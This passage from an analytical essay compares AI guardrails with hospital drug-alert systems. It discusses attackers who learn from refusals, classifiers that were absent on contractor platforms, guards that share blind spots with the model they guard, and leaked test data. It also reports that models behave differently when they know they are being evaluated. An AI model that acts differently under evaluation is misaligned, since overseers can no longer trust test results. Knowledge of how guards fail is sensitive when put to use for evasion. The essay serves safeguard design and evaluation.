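If the guardrail blocked 99.9% of attempts, the chance would be about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will have a better chance than this, and one who keeps repeating a bad idea will have a worse one. A detection rate measured last month may not hold for new attacks, because attackers change their methods to get past the guardrail. A sepsis model's sensitivity can also drift, but usually without anyone trying to lower it.

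An attacker who keeps trying leaves evidence. A developer can see 49 blocked requests from one account and close it before the fiftieth, although a careful attacker will spread the requests over many accounts. Some of the worst failures don't require clever wording from an attacker at all, as when the biology classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms weren't running. Hospital experience is a good guide to mistakes like this, which a company can make before any attack, though it is a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed.

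### Nobody reads the warning

When a guardrail blocks a request, usually no doctor or pharmacist reads the warning and decides whether it makes sense. The lesson about alert fatigue doesn't apply here because users can't ignore a block. The danger is closer to that of Philadelphia's nearly hard stop, which delayed treatment for patients who needed it. Anthropic's fallback is milder because a weaker model still answers the user.

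Guardrails that block requests automatically still rely on human attention elsewhere, from the staff who review flagged conversations and the people who approve agents' actions. Blocking also removes the feedback that overrides provide. In hospitals, override comments such as the one about cyclosporine eye drops helped staff find broken rules. A chatbot's users can't give similar feedback unless the developer lets them report wrong blocks and someone reads the reports.

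### Harms that are hard to count

Michigan's researchers had 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis to study, but AI companies have few confirmed cases of catastrophic misuse and no equivalent of a blood test to confirm whether a conversation was part of a plot. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes misuse through individual case studies from December 2025 to August 2026, which show how attackers work but not what share of attacks the safeguards stop.

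Even a huge sample may be weak evidence of how common misuse is. Finding no misuse in 133 million exchanges would suggest a true rate below about 1 in 44 million if Sonnet 5 had missed nothing and every red-teaming exercise was genuine. But paid contractors doing assigned tasks aren't typical of the public, and nobody knows what the model missed.

Hospitals also struggle to count rare drug injuries. A partial solution is the Leapfrog test, which uses invented cases so that hospitals don't have to wait for injuries. Developers can test their guardrails with invented attacks in the same way. This measures the miss rate only for attacks that someone thought of, which is a reason to use varied testers, including the US and UK government teams that Anthropic allows to test its systems on an ongoing basis.

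### Guards that share a model's blind spots

In the San Francisco overdose, the robot and the barcode scanner both relied on the same wrong order. A guard classifier can have a similar problem if it depends on the model it guards. A language model writes the training examples for Anthropic's classifiers, and the 2026 probe reads the main model's internal activations. If the models don't represent a new technique as dangerous, the main model may explain it and the guard may not block the explanation.

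Anthropic also uses its models to check its own safety work. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the August risk assessment. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a note about the conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing Claude models. It still contained three criticisms that Anthropic called fair, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A check can therefore be useful even when the checker and the system it checks share an origin, though agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

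Developers can measure the overlap by running both on the same attacks and counting how many both miss, as with the invoice-paying agent. A guard from a different developer, or a plain text search for a few listed terms, might have different weaknesses. Testing this would take little effort, and the result might well differ between biology and hacking.

### Retesting overnight

Kassakian and colleagues in Oregon thought it unrealistic to retest every rule after every change to the record system. That conclusion does not apply to frontier guardrails, because a developer can save a million conversations, replay them through a new classifier overnight and compare the results. A hospital that wants to know how nurses respond to a new alert has to wait for patients to arrive.

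Fast testing helps only with the routes and cases that someone includes in the tests. The biology classifiers could have scored perfectly on every test for eleven months while contractors used models that lacked the classifiers. Test questions can also leak into training data. The Mythos 5 review reported that this had happened with some evaluations, so a later model might have been trained on the answers.

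Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models act differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that this awareness may be more common than it believes. A prescribing rule treats invented and real patients the same way. A small classifier that only scores text is probably closer to the rule in this respect than to the model it guards, so a fast retest should be more reliable for the classifier than for the model's own refusals.
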